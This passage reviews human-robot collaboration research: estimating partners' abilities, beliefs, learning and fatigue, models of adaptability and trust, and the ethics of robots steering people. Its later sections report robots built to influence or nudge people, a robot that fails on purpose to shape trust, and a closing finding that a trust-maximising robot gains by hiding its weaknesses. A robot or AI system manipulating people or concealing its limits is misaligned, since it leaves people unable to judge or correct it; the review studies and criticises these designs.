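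Lee and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus for correcting the person's false beliefs about it. The bonus is the overlap between the believed and true probabilities of each outcome, Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ). Suppose the robot can never pick up a bag of sweets, but the person puts its chance of success at a half. The overlap is 0 for success plus 0.5 for failure, or 0.5 in total. If the robot twice hovers over the sweets to signal that it can't take them, the person's counts of successes and failures go from 1 and 1 to 1 and 3, and the overlap rises to 0.75.

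### The shopping experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the model with a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, at a table with four kinds of goods. Participants knew the shopping list but could not tell the robot what was on it. They could not pick up a corrosive cleaning agent, and the robot could not pick up sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks that showed only under ultraviolet light. A participant had a 50 per cent chance of picking a good cup, and the robot had an 80 per cent chance. Each had six turns to help fill a list of eight or nine items. Participants could also signal that they wanted an item but were unable to take it.

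The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded four who failed a consistency check. Each person played five rounds, either with the TICC robot or with one that inferred the shopping list but had no model of ability. Teams with the TICC robot earned significantly more over the last three rounds (t(22) = 3.47, p = 0.002), although only the fourth round showed a significant difference by itself. Participants also reported more trust in the TICC robot at the end (p = 0.037). Their survey answers about whether the robot trusted them, understood what they could do, and could infer their intentions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

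The gain in reward is better supported than the trust result. Running several tests in one study raises the risk of chance findings. A Bonferroni correction for the four survey questions would require p < 0.0125, which the trust result doesn't meet. The TICC robot also differed from the comparison robot in two ways. It learned the participants' abilities and earned a bonus for showing them its own, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The participants' limits were fixed and clear-cut, which makes them much easier to learn than those of somebody with a sore shoulder.

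### Abilities the person never tests

The counts change only when a person tries something, and people who know they can't lift a part seldom try. Tisnikar and colleagues instead infer what a person can do from the whole course of a shared job, including what the person left undone. Their method, Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM), describes a person by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as picking things up in the kitchen. In the model, an action has no effect if the person lacks an ability it requires.

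After each job, the robot samples 500 possible lists of abilities. For each list, it simulates the best joint plan for a person with exactly those abilities and compares the result with what happened. It keeps the list only if the difference is below a threshold. The estimate for each ability is the share of kept lists that include it. This technique, called approximate Bayesian computation, uses simulation in place of a likelihood that would take too long to calculate.

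Suppose a household robot has carried every box upstairs while the person worked on the ground floor. Of the 500 sampled lists, 40 lead to plans close to this division of work, and 6 of those 40 include the ability to carry a box upstairs. The estimate is 0.15, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the robot plans the next job as though the person can't carry a box upstairs.

In a tidying game with 20 abilities, CE-CM's estimates of what simulated partners could do were almost perfect after five jobs. The partners corrected about 75 per cent of the robot's actions at first. By the end they corrected fewer than 30 per cent or fewer than 5 per cent, depending on their limits. But these partners always followed their best plan, and the penalties in the game made some plans clearly better than others.

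Real people are less predictable. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Each person played 15 rounds under rules that took away some of their abilities, which gave 225 trajectories. CE-CM compared each list of abilities with a single plan, and people seldom followed that plan closely even when the list was correct, so the robot rejected the true list along with the false ones. It typically kept fewer than 10 samples per task and often couldn't update its estimate.

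An extended version, CE-CM-Div, generates up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if any plan is close to what the person did. By the fifth task it had kept between 120 and 175 samples, and its estimates were much better. The error in the table is the share of the ten abilities in the game that the robot got wrong.

| What the player could not do | Error with one plan (CE-CM) | Error with diverse plans (CE-CM-Div) |
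|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The remaining errors are large. Going by the game's list of ten abilities, players who couldn't handle vegetables lacked three, as did those who couldn't handle plates or deliver. A robot that assumed full ability would therefore have had an error of about 0.30 in both cases, hardly worse than CE-CM-Div. The study of human players did not report this comparison. It also ran the inference afterwards on recordings, so it can't show whether better estimates would have improved the teamwork.

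In tests with simulated cooks, CE-CM assigned far fewer impossible actions than a robot that assumed its partner had full ability. But for two of the three types of partner, its plans clashed with the partner's about as often as that robot's did. Knowing what someone can do rules out some plans, but it doesn't show which of the remaining plans they will follow.

CE-CM must also be given the job's goal and the person's preferences in advance. The TICC robot can learn the goal, but its estimates of ability depend on attempts or signals. Neither method fully solves the problem of the untouched heavy part, where both the goal and the person's ability are unknown.

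A helpful partner can make a limitation harder to spot. If two people carry a table and one can't raise an arm, the other may lower their end to keep the table level, and an observer sees nothing wrong. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* with pairs of simulated robots, one of which had a hidden limit on its movements. Their method scores each possible limit by how well it explains the actions of both robots.

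In the most complex setting, which used arms on mobile bases, the error after eight demonstrations was 0.009, against 0.042 when the method considered only the limited robot's actions and 0.250 for CE-CM-Div. A new helper then took over and had to carry the object around obstacles. It succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 26 per cent for a helper with no information about the limit and 70 per cent for one with exact information. The helper also had the rule the robots used to choose their actions, and no robot will have such a rule for a person.

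### What the person has not seen

A person who reaches for a clean plate that the robot has already taken will fail, however skilled they are. If the robot mistakes the failure for clumsiness, it may take over the plating when it only needed to let the person see the plate.

*Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that tracks what a person knows about the state of a simulated steakhouse kitchen. The planner stores the kitchen's true state and a second copy that represents the person's beliefs. The modelled person has a 120-degree field of view and registers an object after it has been in view for three time steps. When they turn away, the copy keeps the last state they saw. They choose their next subtask based on this copy, so they may set off to do something the robot has already done.

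The robot simulates short sequences of moves, including some that would bring it into the person's view, and estimates how each would affect the rest of the job. In one kitchen, it walked beside the person for three steps so that they would notice the onion it was carrying. Across six simulated kitchens, teams needed an average of 152 actions with this planner and 165 with one that assumed the person could see everything.

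Hsu and colleagues then tested the planner with 27 people, using a screen that blacked out everything outside the player's field of view. In a kitchen with work surfaces on three sides, the planner significantly reduced the gap between what people believed and the true state of the kitchen (p = 0.015). People also broke off or corrected fewer of their own actions (p = 0.012). In a kitchen built around an island, neither measure differed significantly. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to people being able to see the whole kitchen whenever they served a dish at the island. Some participants found the robot's movements confusing, perhaps because a detour made for their benefit can look like a mistake.

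The experiment gave the robot an accurate model of what people could see. With a real person, the robot has to infer this from its own sensors. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate what a teammate believes about a household as the robot and teammate move around it. They have extended the method from simulation to a physical robot.

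Correcting every false belief would be tiresome for the person and slow for the robot. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) steps in only when a false belief blocks the task. In the paper's example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he fails to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. This avoids needless interruptions, but David wastes time searching. The steakhouse robot takes a few extra steps earlier to prevent such mistakes, which makes more sense when an error is hard to undo.

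### Practice and fatigue

The TICC-POMDP's counts of successes and failures are slow to reflect a change in ability. A new worker who has mastered the job after 10 successes and 30 failures will need 20 successes in a row before the robot's estimate reaches a half. The robot could shrink the old counts slightly before each update, but its estimate would then fluctuate more when the person's ability was stable. In simulation, CE-CM coped with one sudden change. The partner switched to a different set of limits after five tasks, and CE-CM's error later fell to about 0.1.

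Improvement with practice is gradual and tends to follow a regular curve, which a robot can use to look ahead. *Learning Coordination Policies over Heterogeneous Graphs for Human-Robot Teams* (2023) gives the time a person takes as

y = c + k · e^(−ri)

where i is the number of times they have done the task before, c is the time they will eventually settle at, k is how much slower they are at first, and r is how fast they learn. The formula comes from earlier work by Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), in *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies*, who timed 20 people as they assembled six LEGO kits five times each. Average times fell along a curve of this shape.

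Suppose a person starts at 100 seconds and will eventually reach 60, with r = 0.5, while the robot always takes 80 seconds.

| Attempt | Person | Robot | Person's total so far | Robot's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 80 s | 100 s | 80 s |
| 2 | 84 s | 80 s | 184 s | 160 s |
| 3 | 75 s | 80 s | 259 s | 240 s |
| 4 | 69 s | 80 s | 328 s | 320 s |
| 5 | 65 s | 80 s | 393 s | 400 s |

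Suppose a person starts out slower than the robot at a job but would overtake it on the third attempt and make up the lost time by the fifth. A scheduler that judges by the first attempt will give the job to the robot permanently. Liu and colleagues add a term to the scheduler's objective that rewards spreading each task around the team, so that the scheduler learns who is good at what and people can improve. In their experiment with 90 people, schedules that favoured this exploration significantly improved efficiency and how fluently the team worked together.

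*Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) combines task times with a model of where the person moves. The robot updates both after each round of a repeated job, then plans who does what and how its arm should move. In a painting task with 32 participants, learning each person's speed made the plans significantly more time-efficient, and learning their movements kept the robot significantly farther from them. Participants ranked the versions that learned their movements significantly higher. Half of the participants had learned to brush slowly and half to brush quickly, so the differences in speed were steadier than they would be on a real shift. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes consistent behaviour, which fatigue may disrupt.

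Fatigue counteracts the learning curve, so a robot that relies on the curve will predict that a worker speeds up late in a shift, when they are more likely to slow down. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) cites work in which a robot adapts to a person's physical fatigue, and a workshop system that reallocates tasks when it detects fatigue. Mental strain is harder to measure, but *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) proposes a way to estimate it during assembly with a colour and depth camera, without sensors on the worker's body.

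However well a robot estimates fatigue, somebody still has to decide who should bear it. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a scheduler that minimises the time taken and either the whole team's fatigue or one individual's. Minimising the team's fatigue can conflict with minimising an individual's, because giving the heavy lifting to the strongest worker may keep the total low while wearing that person out. The review notes that such systems raise the question of what a fair allocation would be.

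### Working round a weakness or coaching the person

The robot can most easily respond to a weakness by taking over the task, but then the person gets no practice and the robot gets no new evidence of what they can do. Without that evidence, it can't correct an estimate that was too low, perhaps because of a few unlucky attempts. Help can also hide a lack of skill from the person. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, warn that people who share control with a machine may be unable to tell its corrections from their own actions, and cite evidence of skill loss under automation in surgery, aviation and driving.

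Their alternative is to help people practise where they have most to gain. For each situation, the system estimates how well the person would do with help and how well they would do alone. If the two estimates are close, the situation is either too easy or too hard to teach them much. If the gap is large, the system steers the person towards that situation and reduces its help once they get there. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with 60 people across simulated racing and parallel parking. People's unaided skill improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary shared control, and they had half as many collisions as when practising alone.

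Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that a learner and a coach want different things. The learner wants to do well now and is happy to accept help, while the coach wants the learner to do well later without it. In their Coaching Game, the coach's reward is therefore the performance the learner would achieve if help stopped immediately. The learner's skill is hidden, so the coach keeps a belief about it and updates this belief from how long the learner takes. The command that reaches the machine is a mixture,

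a = λ · a_expert + (1 − λ) · a_learner

and the coach chooses λ from moment to moment, separately for each control.

The researchers tried this with 33 people learning to fly a simulated racing drone, 11 with each of three coaches. Training lasted up to 15 laps, or about 40 minutes, and the participants flew without help before and after it.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
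|---|---|---|
| Adapts to skill and situation | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fades help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% (not significant) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Corrects as little as possible | 6.2% (not significant) | 1.11 (not significant) |

People clearly improved with the adaptive coach. The evidence that it is better than the others is weaker, because the direct comparisons between groups gave p-values from 0.09 to 0.16. The study also had no group that practised alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

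Both coaching studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and can teach the learner something. In real work, a mistake such as dropping a heavy part on somebody's foot can hurt people, and practice won't remove a limit set by an injury. Even when coaching would work, it may not be worth the time. In the learning-curve example, a temporary worker who will do the job four times should leave it to the robot, while somebody who will do it every day should learn it. Even the daily worker may not want to learn it, and the robot can't find that out by measuring their skill.

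## Estimating whether the person will change their plan

A person who could do a job another way may still refuse to. Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward sensor can then detect the way out. The person doesn't know this and starts turning the table the other way, which looks quicker. The robot can go along with them and lose its view of the door, or keep turning its own way, in which case the person may or may not follow. The better choice depends on how likely this person is to change their plan, which the robot may have to estimate after only a minute with them.

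### Modes, memory and adaptability

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes people in this situation with the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model (BAM). A mode is a way of finishing the task that specifies what both partners should do. Here the two modes are turning the table clockwise and anticlockwise. The person follows one mode and assumes the robot's mode is the one it followed most often in its last k actions. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. The model also allows a small chance that the person takes an action that fits neither mode, and such an action doesn't change the robot's estimate of α.

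The assumption of a short memory comes from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. A short memory also keeps the model small, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with k.

The robot starts with a belief over five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five are equally likely, the mean is 0.5. Suppose the person has seen the robot turn the table clockwise and still turns it anticlockwise. The likelihood of this refusal is 1 − α, which is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the five values. Bayes' rule gives new probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the mean falls to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If the person had switched at the first opportunity, the mean would have risen to 0.75.

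### How long to insist

The table doesn't move while the partners push in opposite directions, so each refusal delays the team. Suppose finishing the robot's way is worth 20 points, finishing the person's way is worth 15, and each lost step multiplies the eventual reward by 0.95. If the robot gives way now, the team gets 15. If m is the mean adaptability, insisting for one more step and then giving way if the person refuses is worth 0.95 × (20m + 15(1 − m)).

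| Refusals so far | Probability that α = 0 | Mean adaptability | Value of insisting once more | Value of giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 16.63 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 15.44 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 15.04 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 14.80 | 15 |

This robot keeps insisting after the first two refusals and gives way after the third. If each lost step multiplied the reward by 0.9 instead, it would give way after the first. How long it insists therefore depends on how much delay reduces the reward, as well as on the person.

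The full method makes this comparison over the whole task by treating α as the hidden variable in a MOMDP. The visible part of the state consists of the table's angle and both partners' modes over the last three steps, which gives 734 combinations, or 3,670 states with the five values of α. In a job with several stages, the robot might disagree with someone who is doing the right thing if disagreeing has little downside at that stage and what it reveals about α will be useful later.

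### The table-carrying experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method online with a simulated version of the table task. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the robot HERB responding. To encourage them to prefer the worse direction, the researchers told them the table was already turned slightly that way. They excluded from the analysis anyone who chose the robot's direction from the start or failed attention checks, which left 69 participants.

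Each person worked with one of three robots. The first never gave way, the second used BAM, and the third used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a round so that the robot can learn the person's preference. By the end, 57 per cent of the people with the BAM robot had adopted the better strategy, compared with 26 per cent of those who cross-trained (p = 0.036). Everyone whose robot never gave way adopted the better strategy, because they couldn't finish otherwise.

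Participants rated the BAM robot as more trustworthy than the inflexible one (p = 0.048), but their satisfaction with the teamwork did not differ significantly between the two. The trust result is weak evidence because it only just passes the usual significance threshold and the researchers tested several ratings. The BAM robot's ratings for trustworthiness, reasonable actions and collaboration were no worse than the cross-trained robot's, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

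The researchers decided in advance which direction was better, and no real robot moved a table through a door. The experiment therefore shows that people will switch, but not how much a real team would gain from switching.

An earlier pilot with 30 people showed why the length of memory, k, matters. With a memory of one step (k = 1), the partners kept swapping plans in 23 per cent of cases. The robot would switch to the person's plan just as the person switched to the robot's, so they still disagreed. The person then returned to their original plan, which the robot had been following one step earlier. The robot mistook this for adaptation and raised its estimate of α. With k = 3, it could recognise that the person had gone back to their own plan.

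### People learn that the robot will give in

BAM treats α as constant throughout a task. If α were a stable trait, a robot could learn it once and use it in every later task. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments relevant to whether α is stable.

In the first study, 43 people did the table task in two parts, and the robot reset its belief about α between the parts. People who trusted the robot more at the start, and those who had less confidence in their own ability, were more likely to adapt in the first part. The researchers expected that if the robot gave way to people who did not adapt, they would trust it more and be more willing to adapt later. Their trust did rise (p < 0.001), but only 13 per cent of them adapted in the second part. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen (p = 0.033), probably because their own way had worked.

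In the second experiment, 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had not adapted to the robot with the table, 79 per cent did not adapt in the hallway either. Some had learned that the robot would give in; one wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Only half of the people who had adapted with the table adapted again, and some of the rest cited the convention of walking on the right.

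The results suggest that whether people adapt depends more on their experience with the robot than on a fixed trait. In a separate study of the hallway task alone, 48 per cent of 65 people adapted. People who had already adapted with the table adapted in the hallway at almost the same rate, 50 per cent. If α were simply a trait, they should have adapted more often than people in general, though this comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate samples. Those who had seen the robot give way adapted only 21 per cent of the time. Behaviour with the table explained about 12 per cent of the variation in the hallway.

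When a robot gives way, it avoids a stand-off but makes the next one more likely. A robot that carries its estimate of α from one job to the next may therefore predict a refusal correctly without accounting for how its own earlier behaviour helped to cause it.

People also learn to resist a robot that repeatedly tries to influence them. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each encounter an autonomous car 36 times. The car was programmed to try to make them slow down, on the assumption that they would respond to the same move in the same way every time. Drivers often yielded at first, but by the last encounter those online passed the car more often and those in the simulator got further along the road (both p < 0.001).

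Sagheb and colleagues replace the fixed trait with two hidden variables: the person's current strategy and how that strategy changes in response to the robot. They tried a simplified version with 11 people who repeatedly crossed paths with a drone. The drone varied how close a person had to come before it gave way, so people could not learn when it would back off. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time reversing than a drone with a fixed rule. That behaviour is a doubtful model for a workshop, where people need to predict what a robot arm will do.

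A simpler remedy is to give old evidence less weight, as a robot can when counting a person's successes and failures. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, a 2026 simulation study, does this in its running estimate of how a person is behaving. The robot can then notice that someone has become less willing to cooperate, but it can't determine why from this method alone.

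### When only the robot can move things

If two people moving a table disagree about which way to go, the table stops. Disagreement doesn't have to stop a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, because only the arm's movements affect the task. A robot designed only to finish the task well would ignore the joystick and go to whichever goal it rated higher.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) prevents this by adding a penalty for disagreement to the reward function. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points, the other was worth 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32. Three steps of disagreement cancel nearly all of the 1-point gain, so insisting is worthwhile only if the person is likely to switch goals soon. The robot also has to infer the person's goal, because they could push the joystick up to reach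 either object. Its belief therefore covers combinations of goal and adaptability. The penalty at each step depends on how clearly the person can tell that the robot is heading for a different goal.

The researchers had 51 people use the arm to clear two bottles from a table. They asked each person which bottle they wanted to take first, then made the other one the better goal. Some participants worked with a robot that always went to the better goal, and some with one that followed their preference. The rest had the adaptive robot, and 9 of these 16 people guided it to the better bottle in the last of three trials. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed their preference changed goals at any point.

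The adaptive robot scored significantly higher than the robot that followed people's preferences (p = 0.001) but lower than the one that ignored them. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored their preferences (p = 0.010). Trust in the adaptive robot and the one that followed their preferences did not differ significantly, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

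Choosing the size of the penalty is a more serious problem. In later simulations, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that the robot always ignored the person when the penalty was below 0.32, and almost always followed them when it was 0.45 or more. The useful range is narrow, and the experiment used a value at its edge. A designer cannot work out the right value from the task itself. The researchers suggest varying the penalty over the course of the task, or modelling trust directly as a hidden variable.

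### Telling people what to do, and why

So far the robot has expressed its plan only through its actions, but it could also ask the person to turn the table the other way. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) add speech to the model and give each person a second hidden parameter, compliance, which is the probability that the person switches after a spoken command. They keep it separate from adaptability because someone who doesn't adapt to the robot's actions may still accept a spoken request. In data they collected to set the robot's starting beliefs, most people switched as soon as the robot told them to.

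The robot could instead tell the person, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The model treats this as an action that may raise the person's adaptability. The planner chooses at each step whether to speak or to keep turning the table.

An online experiment with 151 people compared three robots. One could only act, one could also give commands, and one could also make the statement about knowing the best way.

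| What the robot could do | People who adopted its strategy |
|---|---|
| Act only | 60% |
| Act and say it thought it knew the best way | 79% |
| Act and give commands | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than the statement or silence, and trust in the robot that gave them was equivalent to trust in the silent one. The statement had no significant advantage over silence. The researchers could not show that trust in the robot that made the statement was equivalent to trust in the silent one. They interpret this as a loss of trust, but it doesn't prove that trust was lower. Some participants did dislike the statement, and one wrote that the robot "felt like he knew better than humans". In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot left out the words "I think" and 90 per cent adapted, but the improvement over the first wording was not significant.

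These results also weaken the idea that adaptability is a trait. Two in five people did not adapt to the robot's movements alone, but everyone in a similar group adapted when the robot could give commands. Many of the people BAM would classify as non-adaptable may not have understood what the robot was suggesting.

The experiment was a poor test of explanations because the robot never said that it needed to see the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that participants had no way to check the robot's claim and may have found it unhelpful or even offensive. A specific reason may work better. In one example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimated probability that a person would help fell to 0.05 after the person refused twice. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests,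 and the estimate rose to 0.8. This is a single interaction, but the person's willingness depended on more than their character.

Factories are often too noisy for speech, and a designer may have to write a phrase for every action the robot might ask the person to take. Nikolaidis and colleagues also cite evidence that people expect a talking robot to be more physically capable than it is, so they can lose trust in it when it fails.

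### People who learn what the robot can do

In BAM, a person either copies the robot's plan or keeps their own. People can also adapt in other ways, for example by moving an object when they see that the robot is about to hit it. To do this they need to know the robot's limits. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) therefore models a person who chooses the best response to the robot's action given what they currently believe about the robot. Their beliefs become more accurate as they watch it work.

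In their experiment, a person put cups into a bin while a robot cleared two bottles from the same table. The robot did not know where one of the bins was, so when it reached for the nearer bottle it could knock the bin holding the cups off the table. It also could not lift the farther bottle when that bottle was full of water. The person did not know about either limitation at the start. The team's score was the number of objects in the bins at the end of each round.

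| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to take both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, a person who sees the robot try an action has a 0.9 chance of learning the best response to it, and learns nothing about how to respond to other actions. If the robot tries for both bottles in all three rounds, it scores 0 in the first. It can then expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, because the person has had two chances to learn by then. The total is about 7.6, compared with about 6.8 for taking only the nearer bottle each time. The robot therefore does best by failing on purpose in the first round, so that the person can learn about the full bottle and use that knowledge in later rounds.

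The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed people learn everything from any single demonstration. That robot took the nearer bottle first, because it expected to teach the same lesson while losing fewer points, and then tried for both. But a person who sees the bin fall does not learn that the other bottle is too heavy. Under the first model's assumptions, this plan's expected score is only 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6 points.

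With 60 participants, teams with the robot that failed on purpose scored 42 per cent more when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52 per cent more when the experimenter asked people after each round and told the robot. The advantage was significant overall (p < 0.001). People learned more slowly than the model predicted. After one failed attempt at both bottles, 73 per cent emptied the bottle in the next round, compared with a predicted 90 per cent, although everyone had learned to do so by the third.

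Planning is also much easier when the robot knows what the person has learned. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that the robot should then keep repeating the best action the person has learned to respond to, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions and rounds. If the robot has to infer what the person knows, the number of states is 3 to the power of the number of robot actions.

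A deliberate failure makes sense when the only loss is a few cups and more rounds remain. Failing on purpose would be a dangerous way to show someone that the robot can't hold a heavy part. The advantage also shrinks over many rounds, because people eventually learn the robot's limits anyway.

### The objection to steering people

Some critics see a robot that tries to change people's minds as manipulative. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which draws on a literature review and focus groups, lists manipulation as a threat to autonomy and says a robot might manipulate people by nudging them. One worry is that a robot could promote its manufacturer's interests. The danger is greater when people are unaware of the influence, as children or elderly people may be.

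Sagheb and colleagues call a robot influential if it changes what a person does and earns more reward as a result, even if the person doesn't benefit. In their driving studies, participants scored points for making progress, while the robot car scored points for slowing them down. They warn that careless influence can harm people and present their framework as a way to regulate it.

Nikolaidis and colleagues defend steering people in collaborative work by arguing that a robot may have information the person lacks. If the robot always follows, the team may carry the table without seeing where they are going or pick up a bottle with an unstable grip. They propose that the robot act as an equal partner, guiding people who are willing to change and giving way to those who insist, so that the person keeps the final say. The trust ratings suggest that people don't resent being guided.

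This defence works only if the robot knows better. In all of these experiments, the researchers told the robot which strategy was best, and BAM gives the robot no way to discover that its strategy is wrong. Suppose a sore shoulder prevents a person from carrying the table the robot's way. Each time they refuse, the robot lowers its estimate of their adaptability but stays just as confident in its own plan. It eventually gives way because it concludes that the person is stubborn. A better model would also treat the value of each strategy as uncertain, so that a refusal could count as evidence that the person's way is better.

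People must also be able to insist on their own plan in practice. In the table task, people who hold out must wait while nothing moves, and some may give in because they are tired of waiting. Trustworthiness ratings can't distinguish them from people the robot persuaded. In the shared-control simulations, the robot sometimes recognised that a person would not change their mind only when it was already close to the other bottle, so it carried on and took it.

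Commands raise a similar difficulty, because they were the most effective way to change people's behaviour but gave people no reason they could check. If the robot instead says it can't see the door, the person can answer that they can see it and will guide them both through. Giving a reason would respect the person's judgement better, even if fewer people complied.

The case for steering is weakest outside shared tasks. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a home robot could one day "nudge" its user to take breaks and sleep more. When a person and a robot move a table, they share the goal of getting through the door, and steering can be defended on the grounds that the robot's plan is better. But someone who stays up late may understand the harm and still choose to do it.

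## Trust, self-interest and obstruction

A low estimate of adaptability predicts that a person will refuse the robot's plan, but doesn't show why. The person may doubt that the robot can do the job, or may gain something by refusing. They may have lost interest in the task, or want to see what the robot does when somebody gets in its way. The robot's next step should depend on the reason. A few visible successes may win over someone who doubts the robot, but they won't persuade a hurried driver to let it into a lane, and they may encourage a curious child to stay and play.

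### Trust as a hidden quantity

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues make trust the hidden variable in a POMDP, which they call the trust-POMDP. Trust, written θ, runs from 1 to 7. In their task, a person and a robot arm clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object themselves.

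The first part of the model describes how trust changes after each outcome e, such as the robot moving the can or the person taking the glass:

θ′ ~ N(kₑθ + cₑ, σₑ²)

The new level of trust comes from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the old level, with separate constants for each outcome. The second part gives the probability that the person lets the robot carry on:

P(carry on) = S(p · r_success + (1 − p) · r_failure), with p = S(gθ + h)

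Here p is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success. It depends on their trust and on the object, since g and h differ between objects. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Stepping in scores 0, so the model is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1.

A success is worth 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. A dropped bottle costs nothing, because the bottles are sealed, but a dropped can costs 4 points and a broken glass 9. Putting these rewards into the formula gives the probability that the person lets the robot carry on:

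| Person's estimate of the robot's chance | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Someone who thinks the robot has an even chance of succeeding will usually let it take a bottle but almost never the glass. The robot therefore has a reason to start with the bottles, although they are worth the least. Each success raises the person's trust, so they may not intervene when the robot later reaches for the glass.

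Chen and colleagues learned the constants from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after every object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed about the same or dropped slightly when the person stepped in. The recorded choices were about 20 times as probable under this model as under one in which people's estimates of the robot never change. That is a small gain for at least three extra constants, so the main evidence for the trust-POMDP is how well the robot performed with it.

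### Starting with the bottles

The researchers compared the trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. Both robots succeeded every time, so every intervention lost the team points.

| | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Higher team score | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |

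The percentages for the real robot come from only ten people in each group. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from estimating trust. A robot that always took the bottles, then the can, then the glass might have done as well without any model of the person, but neither experiment tested such a robot.

Average trust rose similarly with both robots. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes raising trust more than later ones. The robot that ignored trust went for the glass first, and people who let it do so gained more trust than they would have later. When the researchers added this effect to the model, the trust-POMDP robot moved the can second instead of fourth.

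### When more trust makes the team worse

If the robot drops the glass nine times in ten, letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, whereas stepping in scores 0. The team therefore does best if the person distrusts the robot enough to step in when it reaches for the glass.

Chen and colleagues explored this case in simulation, with a robot that could also fail on purpose. They cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The planner that maximised the team's score moved the can first to test the person's trust in the robot. The table above shows why the can is a good test. Suppose the person is equally likely to put the robot's chance of success at 0.5 or 0.9. If they let it take a bottle, the probability that they hold the higher estimate rises only to 0.53, but if they let it take the can, it rises to 0.75. Letting it take the glass would raise the probability to 0.95,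 but a failure with the glass would lose 9 points.

If the simulated person let the robot take the can, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose to lower the person's trust before it reached for the glass. If the person stepped in, the robot did not need to do this. A second planner, which maximised trust, started with the glass because people were likely to step in at that stage and so would not see the robot break it. Over 10,000 runs, the first planner averaged −1.33 points and the second −1.67.

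The difference is statistically reliable but small (d = 0.1), and no real people took part. The simulation does show, however, that trust and performance can diverge. A robot that maximises trust has an incentive to hide its weaknesses, which leaves people unable to guard against them.

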